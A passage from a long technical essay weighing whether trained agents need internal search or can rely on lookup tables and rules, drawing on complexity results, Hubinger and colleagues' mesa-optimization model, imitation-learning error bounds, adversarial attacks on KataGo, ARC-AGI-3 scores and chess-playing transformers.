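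The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a road network has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. It turns this into a task where an agent looks for a target hidden in one of the towns. The penalty for travelling between two towns is twice as large if no road joins them, and the agent collects a reward at the end if it has passed through the target's town. With suitable penalties and rewards, the best policy is to follow such a round trip if there is one.

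With 50 towns, the best policy passes through only about 50 beliefs, so the table needs about 50 entries, each giving the next town. But the agent's belief depends on its current town and which towns it has already visited, and there are about 3 × 10^16 such combinations. There are about 3 × 10^62 possible round trips.

Most of the difficulty in planning is finding out which keys the table needs, so planning becomes easy again if somebody supplies a good cover of the beliefs that the best policy reaches. The program can then discard any action that leads away from the cover and compare the few that remain. In the example with the towns, such a cover would almost reveal the route, since each belief reflects which towns the agent has visited so far.

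A small table can exist and still be very hard to find. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with a similar point, that an efficient program to pass the Turing test could exist but be intractable to find. Training has since produced language models that converse well, so this worry has mostly faded for conversation.

### When the features are already given

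Filling a table can be hard even when the keys are chosen in advance. Golowich and colleagues point out that it is also NP-hard to find the best table that has one entry for each possible observation and ignores everything earlier. With 100 observations and four actions, there are 4^100, or about 10^60, ways to fill such a table. The entries can't be chosen one at a time, because each sets the action for every hidden state that produces the same observation, and the other entries affect which of those states the agent reaches.

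Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* for agents with very good features. They assume that the value of every state and action under the best policy is a weighted sum of d known features. The agent sees the full state, its actions have predictable effects, and it has only two or three actions. A fairly small number of samples from the environment contains enough information to find a good policy, but no algorithm can always find one in polynomial time unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm.

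The proof starts from a logic puzzle with many yes-or-no variables. Each clause of the puzzle lists three settings, such as "A is yes, B is no or C is yes", and at least one must hold. The agent starts with some assignment of answers, sees a clause that the assignment violates, and has to flip one of the three variables in it. The correct solution satisfies that clause, so at least one of the three flips brings the agent closer to the solution. The agent earns a large reward for reaching it.

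An agent with the right weights could calculate the best flip at every step and go straight to the solution. It would need to store only d numbers, but finding those numbers is as hard as solving the puzzle. With 100 variables, there are about 10^30 possible assignments.

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) showed in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that, under a stronger assumption, the running time must grow exponentially with the number of features and the length of the task. Karimi and Tan (2025) found in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* that the problem stays hard even if the features fit the values of a whole class of policies, not just the best one. But if the features fit the values of every policy, an agent that can query a simulator about any state can learn efficiently.

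### Worst cases and typical cases

These are all worst-case results. They show that no fast method works for every problem of a certain kind, but a fast method could still work for nearly all the problems anyone cares about. For example, in a large random network of towns where half the possible roads exist, a simple method almost always finds a round trip through every town. Hsu and colleagues also report that a program that sampled beliefs carefully solved Tag in less than five seconds.

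A problem is hard on average if it is hard for typical inputs from some distribution. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, call it a major open question whether the standard worst-case assumption, P ≠ NP, implies that NP contains such problems. *Algorithmic Applications of Hypergraph and Partition Containers* (2022) shows that many well-known NP-hard problems are easier when their inputs are fairly regular, as inputs from natural distributions often are. The average running time can then be exponentially lower than the worst case, but it may still be far too long. For example, 1.9^100 steps is about 170 times fewer than 2^100, but more than 10^27.

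The concentration reply works only if small tables are easy to fill *on average*, over the tasks on which people actually train agents. Claims (a), (b) and (c) don't establish this, because they describe the histories within one task, and how hard a table is to fill depends on the kind of task. Arguing for search on the grounds that tables are hard to fill requires showing that this is true of typical tasks, and the reductions from logic puzzles and road networks don't show that. I don't think general theorems are likely to settle this, and the answer probably differs a lot between tasks.

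Some theorems identify tasks that are easier than the worst case. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) assumes that the agent can guess the hidden state correctly from its latest observation with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. If ρ is 1/2, the chance that at least one of the last seven guesses was right is better than 99%. The agent doesn't know which one, but it can form a good summary of the whole history by keeping a probability for each possibility and combining these with its recent observations and actions. This works even in environments where old information never fades.

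Their planning method runs in *quasipolynomial* time, meaning the exponent grows slowly with the size of the problem. That is much better than exponential growth but can still be impractical. For example, a method that takes n^(log n) steps for a problem of size n, with the logarithm to base 2, takes about 10^30 steps when n is 1,000. An advantage of their condition is that a designer can calculate ρ quickly, whereas calculating the corresponding number in Golowich and colleagues' condition is NP-hard in the worst case.

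### Work hidden in the key

In Kane and colleagues' puzzles, the features are easy to calculate and the weights are hard to find, but with the chess table keyed on the best move, all the work goes into finding the key. The table needs fewer than 5,000 entries, because there are only 64 × 64 pairs of squares a piece could move between, plus a few extra entries for pawn promotions. Anybody could fill it in an afternoon, since each entry just repeats its key.

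A test from another debate helps to detect this trick. Some philosophers have argued that a waterfall could count as playing chess under a suitable interpretation of its movements. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* suggests asking whether having the waterfall makes it easier to compute chess moves. If interpreting the waterfall requires working out each move independently, the waterfall contributes nothing.

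One can similarly ask how much harder it would be to choose an action without the table. Removing the chess table would make it no harder, whereas ALICE could produce almost no replies without its categories. Roy and colleagues' robot is an intermediate case, because computing its key takes a lot of arithmetic, but without the table it would still have to compare routes.

Computing a key can take a lot of computation without involving search. The robot's arithmetic, for example, never compares possible actions. The amount of computation therefore affects whether a table is practical, but the answer to the question about mesa-optimizers depends on the kind of computation that produces the key.

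### When it pays to wait

The work of filling a table can also happen long before anyone uses it. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the example of a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster probably relies on heuristics, but years of play shaped those heuristics, often through explicit searches made with more time.

Working out actions in advance saves effort if the agent uses the results often enough. Suppose that working out an action takes one unit of effort, whether the agent does it now or later. Filling a table with K entries then takes K units, while an agent that works out actions as it goes uses at most one unit per decision. The table takes less effort only if the agent makes more than K decisions.

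At r = 0.1, a table for the simulated runner Cheetah would have 10^13 cells. An agent that made ten decisions a second for ten years would make about 3 × 10^9 decisions, so it would use at most 0.03% of the entries. A designer who could predict which entries the agent would need could fill just those, which is where claim (a) helps. The agent could also save each result in case the same situation comes up again. But if the agent has to decide within a few milliseconds, a table may be worth having even if most of its entries are never used.

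A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a forum version of part of Hubinger and colleagues' paper, proposed a game for which heuristics seem useless. Two players start with an empty string. On each turn, a player adds A or B to the end, and then SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, replaces the whole string with one that looks random. After ten turns, the first player wins if the string's first bit is 1.

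For this fixed start, the table needs at most 62 entries, because the player's own moves are fixed and only the opponent's choices create new cases. A program can fill it by trying every sequence of moves, which takes 2,046 scrambles. If each game instead starts from a random string of 256 bits, there are about 10^77 possible starts, and no known pattern in the function would let them share entries. The program then has to run a new search for each game, which takes a laptop a few thousandths of a second at most.

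The commenter was replying to someone who had suggested that heuristics are enough for any level of performance. That person then limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted they didn't yet know how to define these. The scrambling game isn't realistic, and its designer chose a function built to have no usable patterns. It still shows that search has an advantage when there are many unrelated cases and each takes little computation to solve.

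### A model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues turned this idea into a simple model. They measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, so ten bits are enough to pick out the best policy in about a thousand. The base optimizer has P bits available, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The environment has N instances, and each requires a completely different policy.

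The base optimizer can spend its bits on tuning the model's responses to each instance, or on building a model that does x bits of optimization for itself at run time. Building such a model costs f(x) bits. The rest, P − f(x), has to be divided among the N instances, but the model can apply all x bits to whichever instance it is in. Each instance therefore receives a total of

(P − f(x))/N + x,

and the model assumes that training chooses the x that makes this as large as possible.

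Each extra bit of run-time optimization adds a full bit to every instance, while each bit of training used to build it subtracts only 1/N of a bit per instance. So it is worth increasing x until the next bit would require N bits of training. If f is smooth and curves upwards, this happens where f′(x) = N.

For example, let P be 10^6 and f(x) be 100x². Then f′(x) = 200x, and the best x is N/200. The training budget also limits x to 100, since 100 × 100² = 10^6.

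| Instances (N) | Best x | Tuning bits per instance | Total bits per instance | Total if x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

With 1,000 instances, the best model does five bits of search, but this improves the total by only a quarter of a percent. With a million instances, search makes it 100 times larger.

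### What counts as an instance?

Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote that N is somewhat vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at different levels. The concentration reply applies to this choice of level. Suppose somebody trains a robot in a million simulated kitchens. If each kitchen needs its own policy, N is a million, and the whole training budget should go into search. But N is only 1,000 if the kitchens have 1,000 layouts that matter to the robot, and search is then hardly worth having.

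But a correction that leaves N above 20,000 doesn't change the answer in this example, so reducing the count from 10^150 to 10^10 wouldn't be enough. A table with 10^10 one-byte entries would fit on a phone, but a training budget of 10^6 bits would provide only a ten-thousandth of a bit for each entry. The limit on storage that makes Block's machine impossible is therefore much looser than the limit on training.

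More training raises the threshold. With f(x) = 100x², all the training goes into search only if N is at least 20√P, which at P = 10^10 is two million instances instead of 20,000. For any smaller N, the best x stays at N/200 however large P becomes, so all the extra training goes into tuned responses.

The example also makes search look better than it probably is. Picking the best of 2^x random candidates gives about x bits of optimization, so 20 bits takes about a million candidates and 100 bits takes about 10^30. No agent could do that many comparisons, although a cleverer search might need far fewer. Hubinger and colleagues do mention that limited computing power caps x. If the cap were 20, the model would reach it at N = 4,000, and an instance in an environment with a million instances would get about 21 bits in total instead of 100.

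The smooth curve is another generous assumption. Hubinger and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. Suppose any amount of search takes an extra 100,000 bits to set up. With the same numbers as before, search then saves bits overall only when N is above about 6,300.

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* also assumes that f doesn't depend on N, on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere. A commenter objected that a useful search has to contain domain knowledge, or it will repeat work that training has already done. One of the authors agreed that f would vary somewhat, but suspected that environments differ more in how much optimization they need than in how hard optimization is to do. For the model to fail, f would have to grow roughly in line with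 N, which seems unlikely if the instances have much in common. But instances with much in common probably don't need completely different policies either.

### How many bits a table takes

Hubinger and colleagues' other argument for search is based on compression. They compare the length of a table with the length of a program that does the same job, and this argument doesn't depend on N.

In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood (2025) calculated how short a table can be if it stores some representation of every input and output. Suppose the table has m items, counting inputs and outputs separately, and the i-th distinct item appears n_i times. The best code gives shorter labels to more common items, using log2(m/n_i) bits each time the i-th item appears. The total length is therefore at least the sum of n_i × log2(m/n_i) over all distinct items. The program that decodes the labels takes up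 additional space.

Harwood uses this to test whether a program of known size could be a table. Suppose a program is a million bits long and answers many inputs correctly, with no input or output appearing twice. A table of that length can hold about 63,000 items, or 31,500 input-output pairs. If the program gets more than 31,500 inputs right, it can't be a table of this kind.

For large neural networks, the same test needs a huge number of inputs. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters has 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so by the same formula it could hold about 200 billion pairs. The bound also doesn't apply to every set of inputs. If the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 31,500, a plain list of outputs is enough, because each output's position in the list identifies its input.

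A program can fail the test without searching, and it can even use a table. One of Harwood's examples takes the last digit of a whole number and looks up that digit's square. Its table has ten entries, but it gives the right answer for numbers of any length. Harwood counts this as computing the function, because finding the last digit captures something important about the function. Defenders of the concentration reply have this kind of program in mind, with a feature map followed by a small table, so the bound mostly doesn't affect them.

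### One long maze

In the maze example, a model receives a picture of a maze and has to output a route through it. Suppose training uses a single maze whose route has 100,000 left or right turns in no particular pattern. Storing the route takes 100,000 bits. If a general maze-solving program takes 5,000 bits, a base optimizer with a strong bias toward short programs should select the solver. If the route has only 1,000 turns, the optimizer should select a model that stores it.

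Here N is 1, and under the model with P and N, almost no search would be worthwhile. Concentration can't reduce the number of instances any further. So even a perfectly repetitive environment could favour search if the right behaviour is complicated, the program that finds it is short, and training rewards shortness strongly enough.

The last condition is the most doubtful. Hubinger and colleagues expect almost all base optimizers to have some preference for simplicity, and they mention evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple functions. But they also point out that evolution selects DNA, which builds the brain only indirectly, so there is pressure to describe the brain compactly. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts each weight directly, and a network with a fixed number of weights doesn't get smaller when it finds a shorter solution.

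Running time complicates the comparison further, because the solver has to work through the maze every time, whereas a stored route is ready immediately. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect penalties on running time to favour precomputation. They conjecture that neither the smallest circuit that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest layers can be a mesa-optimizer.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum essay from 2022, argues that neural networks can usually put their computation to better use than search. Human programmers tend to write short programs to save their own time, and with unlimited computing power the shortest program is usually some kind of search. The essay's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. For ten items, this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while a slightly longer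 program needs at most 45 comparisons. A neural network has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each output, so any search takes up computation that it could have used for better heuristics. The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes.

A commenter defended the compression argument by suggesting that simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible weights, so training from a random starting point is more likely to find them. The essay's author replied that networks generalize because gradient descent finds functions that are small in a mathematical sense, which doesn't mean they have short descriptions. The essay's point about fixed computation seems right to me for a single pass through a network. It is weaker for a model that can write down intermediate results and run many times before it acts, since Hubinger and colleagues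 note that being able to save and recall information makes search less demanding.

### Rules that replace both

The comparison between tables and search leaves out compact rules that never compare candidates, such as the short routine for multiplication. Long addition is another such rule. A table of sums for every pair of 20-digit numbers would need 10^40 entries, but long addition needs only 200, which give the digit to write and the carry for each pair of digits, with or without a carry from the previous column. With one register to hold the carry, those entries are enough to add numbers of any length.

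Rules can also replace search in games. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three coins from a pile of 100, and whoever takes the last coin wins. The game can go about 2 × 10^26 ways, but a table keyed on the number of coins left needs only 100 entries, one for each pile size. A player who knows to leave a multiple of four whenever possible doesn't need the table, and can play perfectly with a pile of any size. Looking ahead would produce the same moves with more work.

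Such a rule is as compact as a search program and usually much faster, so a base optimizer that penalizes either length or running time should prefer the rule. This greatly weakens the argument that a preference for compact programs favors search. It also explains why N can be misleading in Hubinger and colleagues' model. For example, the coin game has a different instance for every pile size, but one policy covers them all. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* made the same point with GPT-2, an early language model that did very well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text.

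Part of the disagreement is about what counts as search. The 2022 essay mentions Gauss–Jordan elimination, a method for solving sets of linear equations by removing one unknown at a time. The method calculates the answer without evaluating alternatives, so the essay doesn't count it as search. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who argued for the opposite conclusion in the comments, uses "search" for any general-purpose method that takes a description of a problem and returns a good solution. It is easier to argue that training favours search in this broad sense, but a model could then count as searching without ever comparing two plans.

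Compact rules aren't always available, and a small change to a problem can remove them. In the logic puzzles that Kane and colleagues used, each clause lists three settings, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If each clause lists only two, a simple method is always fast. The solver picks a variable, tries an answer, and follows the consequences, since ruling out one setting in a clause forces the other. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver tries the opposite answer, and if that fails too, the puzzle has no solution. If either answer works without a contradiction, the solver can keep it and everything it forced, and move on without ever revising them. With three settings per clause, an early guess may turn out to be wrong much later. The best practical programs for these puzzles therefore use rules to fill in every forced answer, then guess another and backtrack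 when they reach a contradiction.

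## What happens when an agent leaves the situations its table covers?

Whoever fills a table has to predict which situations the agent will meet, and the agent's own behaviour affects what those are. In a comment on Stern's post about ALICE's 10,000 most common inputs, Wallace agreed that what people type depends on the bot's personality and replies. One of the patterns ALICE's users triggered most often was "Who is Dr Richard Wallace", which few people would ask another bot. Wallace thought thousands of inputs were common to all bots, but warned that users go off topic on purpose to break a bot.

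A log of ALICE's conversations records what people say to ALICE in particular. If its developers gave it a new personality, users would say different things, and part of the table would be out of date from the start. Other agents and the passage of time also affect which situations come up. Any estimate of how concentrated the histories are therefore depends on the agent's policy and surroundings.

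### How small errors add up

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Suppose the copy makes a mistake with probability ε per step on the states the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the number of mistakes over T steps can grow with the square of T, rather than staying near εT. This happens because the copy's first mistake may take it to a state the expert never visited, and the recordings contain nothing about what to do there.

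Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give a short version of the argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. They assume the worst case, in which the copy gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it makes T − t + 1 steps wrong. Summing over t gives an expected number of wrong steps of at most εT(T + 1)/2, which is of order εT².

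If ε is 0.001, the copy loses about 4.9 steps on average in a 100-step task, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not compound. In a 1,000-step task it loses about 368 steps, compared with 1, so a copy whose table covers 99.9% of the expert's states can lose more than a third of a long task.

Rajaraman and colleagues also analyse a learner that works like a lookup table, copying the expert in every state the recordings cover and acting arbitrarily in all others. With S states and N recorded runs, its expected loss is at most of order ST²/N, all of it from runs that reach a state missing from the recordings. No method does better in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert for advice in every state it visits. A learner that knows how actions change the state can choose its actions in unrecorded states so that it visits roughly the same states as the expert overall, which reduces the bound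 to order ST^(3/2)/N.

The worst case allows the expert to follow a different rule at every step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that copying works much better when one rule applies throughout. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, a policy that would depart from the expert somewhere in a run with probability p agrees with all N recorded runs with probability (1 − p)^N. If the learner chooses among M policies, one of which is the expert's, any policy that fits every recorded run probably has p below about ln(M)/N. A departure affects at most T steps, so the expected loss is at most about T × ln(M)/N.

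A table with 1,000 entries and two possible actions can be filled in 2^1000 ways, so ln(M) is about 693. For a task of 100 steps, limiting the expected loss to one step takes about 69,000 recorded runs. If the agent needs a separate table for each step, it has 100 times as many entries to learn and needs about 6.9 million runs. The number of runs then grows quadratically with the length of the task again, but only because the table grows with it too. Merging situations that call for the same action therefore makes a table easier to learn as well as smaller.

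### Whether the agent can recover

The other way to avoid quadratic growth is to train the copy on the states it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) prove a bound for this case in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let ε now be the copy's error rate on those states, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The copy's total extra cost is then at most uTε.

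To see why, suppose the expert takes over from the copy after some number of steps. Letting the copy act for one more step before the handover changes the cost only if the copy chooses a different action from the expert, and then by at most u. The copy disagrees with probability ε on average, so letting it act for all T steps instead of none adds at most uTε. With ε at 0.001 and u at 3, a 1,000-step task loses at most three steps on average, instead of 368.

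This bound grows in proportion to T only if u stays small as the task gets longer. Ross and colleagues say that u stays small when the expert can return to its usual states within a few steps. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

Their training method, DAgger, starts by copying the expert's recordings. It then lets the copy act, asks the expert what it should have done in each state it reached, adds those answers to the data and trains again. They tested it on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a floating track. Copying a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were so similar that they contained almost no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. (The game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so recovery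 was unusually easy.)

In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of its actions exactly. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a controller trained to copy it often got stuck against one and had no example of how to get free. DAgger fixed this too, and the controller covered about 3,000 units of stages around 4,200 units long. It chose each button using a weighted sum of screen features, without comparing plans. The planner had done the searching during training, including for situations that only the controller got into.

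With continuous actions, such as the force at a joint, a copy can almost never match the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even in systems where disturbances die away on their own, if the copy is a smooth function of the current state with at most simple random noise added. More complicated policies can avoid the problem, for instance by committing to several actions at a time. Ordinary copying can also avoid it if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough across states. Concentration on a narrow set of states therefore reduces the size of the table needed to describe the expert's behaviour, but in this setting it also leaves less information in the recordings about how to return to those states.

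Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, tested a real table on simulated robots. One policy found the recorded state nearest to the current one and repeated the expert's action. Another was an ordinary neural network trained on the same recordings. Their own method retrieves several nearby states, uses a network to adjust each recorded action for the difference between that state and the current one, and averages the results. Higher scores are better:

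| Robot | Nearest recorded action | Ordinary network | Retrieval with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 712 | 2,314 | 3,546 |
| Ant | −306 | 2,376 | 4,383 |
| Walker | 419 | 2,658 | 4,894 |
| HalfCheetah | −179 | 1,063 | 5,515 |

Using the nearest entry worked well for the thermometer controller because its valve settings did not affect its next readings. A walking robot's small errors do affect its next state and can soon take it away from every entry. Pfeifer and colleagues examined six runs in which the ordinary network failed and their method succeeded. In all six, their behaviour diverged at a state that was rare in the recordings but differed from its neighbours in a familiar way. The adjustment made the stored actions useful a little beyond the states where the expert had taken them, without comparing plans.

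### Opponents who look for gaps

An opponent can also steer an agent towards positions it handles badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A tree search then looks ahead along promising lines and uses the network's estimates to judge the positions it reaches.

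Wang and colleagues trained an attacker by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and having it learn only from its own moves. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. It first played weak early versions, then stronger ones with more search. The first successful attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After the researchers blocked this with a simple rule, a second attacker learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captured.

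The second attacker used about 14% as much computing power for training as KataGo had. Its results depended on how much KataGo searched, measured in visits, or steps of the tree search per move:

| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

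Large, vulnerable rings are rare in ordinary games. Suppose they arise in one game in 1,000 and KataGo loses every such game. This would lower its average win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so ordinary games would hardly reveal the weakness. But an opponent who could produce such a ring in every game would always win. The missing mass under normal play doesn't limit how often such an opponent can cause a miss.

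These results also weaken the case for search as a remedy for unfamiliar situations. More search helped, but 10 million visits can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and KataGo still lost most of the 50 games played at that setting. It typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before. A search that stops before the capture has to rely on these estimates, which probably explains why KataGo so often missed the danger. A program that searches can therefore have gaps in coverage too, if it learned to judge positions through training.

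*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three defences. The first was one KataGo's developers had already adopted, which was to start a small share of its training games from positions with rings. This version reliably beat the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 56% of games against it even at 65,536 visits. The second defence was nine rounds in which the attacker and defender took turns training against each other. The final defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board quite differently, and an attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

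Most of the new attacks still used rings, in arrangements that looked much the same to humans. So the defenders had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning a rule that covered them all. But Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources, which suggests that added entries can work well when opponents do not adapt.

The same approach applies to models that learn chess from written game records. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes some opponents that choose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply, and others that choose the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The second kind leads the model away from familiar games without directly targeting mistakes.

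### Rare events and a changing world

Drivers face few deliberate attackers but many unusual events, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of unusual event, and each happens on average once per 100 million miles. A car then meets one every 1,000 miles on average. After 100 million miles of logging, about 37% of the kinds are missing from the log, so a car using a table built from that log meets an event with no entry about every 2,700 miles.

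With a billion miles of logs, the interval would rise to about 22 million miles. But this assumes that every kind of situation is equally common. If some are far rarer than others, as with chess positions, each extension of the log lengthens the interval by less. An average over miles also gives a mistake on an empty road the same weight as one that kills a pedestrian. Traffic changes too, so a log from before electric scooters became common would contain few examples of how people ride them.

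The *big world hypothesis* generalises this worry. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) credits it to Javed and Sutton, who argued that an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed policy and should keep adapting instead. The 2025 paper adds that an agent inside its environment necessarily has less capacity than that environment. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) argues that an agent with limited memory has to discard some of what it knows to make room for new information, so even an unchanging world can appear to change.

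The hypothesis is a good argument against a fixed table of everything, but the concentration reply does not need such a table. A thermostat is much smaller than the world around it, yet a table of 120 entries is enough because almost nothing in that world affects what the thermostat should do. The size of the environment matters only if the agent's task depends on more of it than the agent can store.

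Constant adaptation doesn't require search either. If 1% of a table's entries go out of date each day, half of them will be wrong after 69 days, but an agent could correct each entry when it next produces a bad result. That works if mistakes do little harm and the same situations return before the entries change again. If they don't return in time, the agent needs a way to choose well the first time it meets a situation. A general rule could do this without search, but only if such a rule exists and the agent can find it.

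### Ways to cover the gaps

Designers can extend a table using the agent's own mistakes. *InfraVLA* (2026) describes a navigating robot that gets help from cameras in its surroundings. When the robot strays from a demonstrated path, a supervisor takes over and steers it back, and the designers add only the return journey to the training data. This targets the states that ordinary demonstrations leave out. The method works less well against an opponent who can look for a new gap after each repair, or for events so rare that the first example comes too late.

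Designers can also limit the agent to a narrower range of situations. A delivery robot that stays inside one hospital meets fewer kinds of obstacle than a car that might go anywhere, and nobody there is likely to spend weeks training an attacker against it. But the robot's success would show only that its job did not need search, and a broader job might still need it.

A third option is to give the agent a safe default, such as stopping or calling a human, for situations without an entry. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reviews methods that request an expert's help only when the model is uncertain, and one that lets the expert decide when to take over. If 1% of situations fall outside the table and a human can deal with each in a minute, calling a human may be practical.

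The default has to be safe in practice, and stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway may not be. The agent also has to detect when a situation is missing from its table. If the table is keyed on exact histories, the lookup simply fails. A feature map compresses histories so that the table is small enough to build, but it gives every history a key, including those its designers never considered. It may therefore assign an unfamiliar situation to an ordinary entry, and nothing will trigger the default. A learned estimate can also fail badly as a warning. KataGo, for example, was confident in games it was about to lose.

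### A test made of unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of games designed to put AI systems in situations that no table could cover in advance. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs tests of reasoning, built the games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and allows a few actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans, so blind trial and error scores poorly.

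The designers avoided existing games, words and familiar symbols. They also checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, because that would mean the games probably had too much in common. They ran random players for up to a million steps to check that nobody could get past the introductory levels by luck.

Humans could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, in a run that ARC Prize verified. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the same setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

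By November, the best systems could act well in games whose screens and rules they had not been given, which the systems of March almost never managed. A table keyed on exact screens can't explain these results, because the games used for official scores are private and a grid with 16 possible colours per cell allows about 10^4,932 different screens. Whatever the systems had learned must apply well beyond the situations in their training data.

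But the scores don't show how they did it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how training can reduce the need to adapt during a test. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that led to them. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used the benchmark's numbering of colours correctly even though the prompt never mentioned it. If developers generated enough practice games for the new benchmark, a private game could have new details but still require a familiar method.

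A system could also do well by exploring each game systematically and planning from what it finds. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used exploration on an early version of the benchmark, which allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game. The current scoring penalises that many actions, but it doesn't count reasoning between actions. A model that compared a thousand plans before pressing a key would score the same as one that chose that key by applying a learned rule.

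## Do trained networks recall, apply rules or search?

Scores alone can't show whether a system searches, so researchers have looked inside trained networks. They have done this most thoroughly for chess, where they also had a prediction to test.

Perfect play at tic-tac-toe takes only a few simple rules, but Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that chess, Go and shogi were different. The best programs for those games combined a trained network with a hand-written tree search, and arguably no other approach would work. A plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. A footnote limits the prediction to reasonable amounts of computation, presumably because a network of unlimited size could hold a complete lookup table.

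A plain network might also play well without searching. It could recall training positions stored with a good move for each, or apply general rules such as "attack the king and queen at once with a knight". Rules like this one still work in new positions, where stored cases no longer help. A network that searches should contain traces of future moves and of more than one option, and should usually benefit from extra time. A network can also combine all three methods, which makes much of the evidence hard to interpret.

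### Strong chess from a plain network

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, came close to building the network in the prediction. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, an engine that uses search, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of how likely a move was to win and took the equivalent of about 24 years of continuous computation. They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the estimate from the board and the move. The largest had 270 million parameters. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest estimate.

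The network reached a grandmaster-level Elo rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. (Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points as the opponent.) Its rating against other programs on the site was only 2,299, perhaps because programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more reliably than humans do and don't resign lost games.

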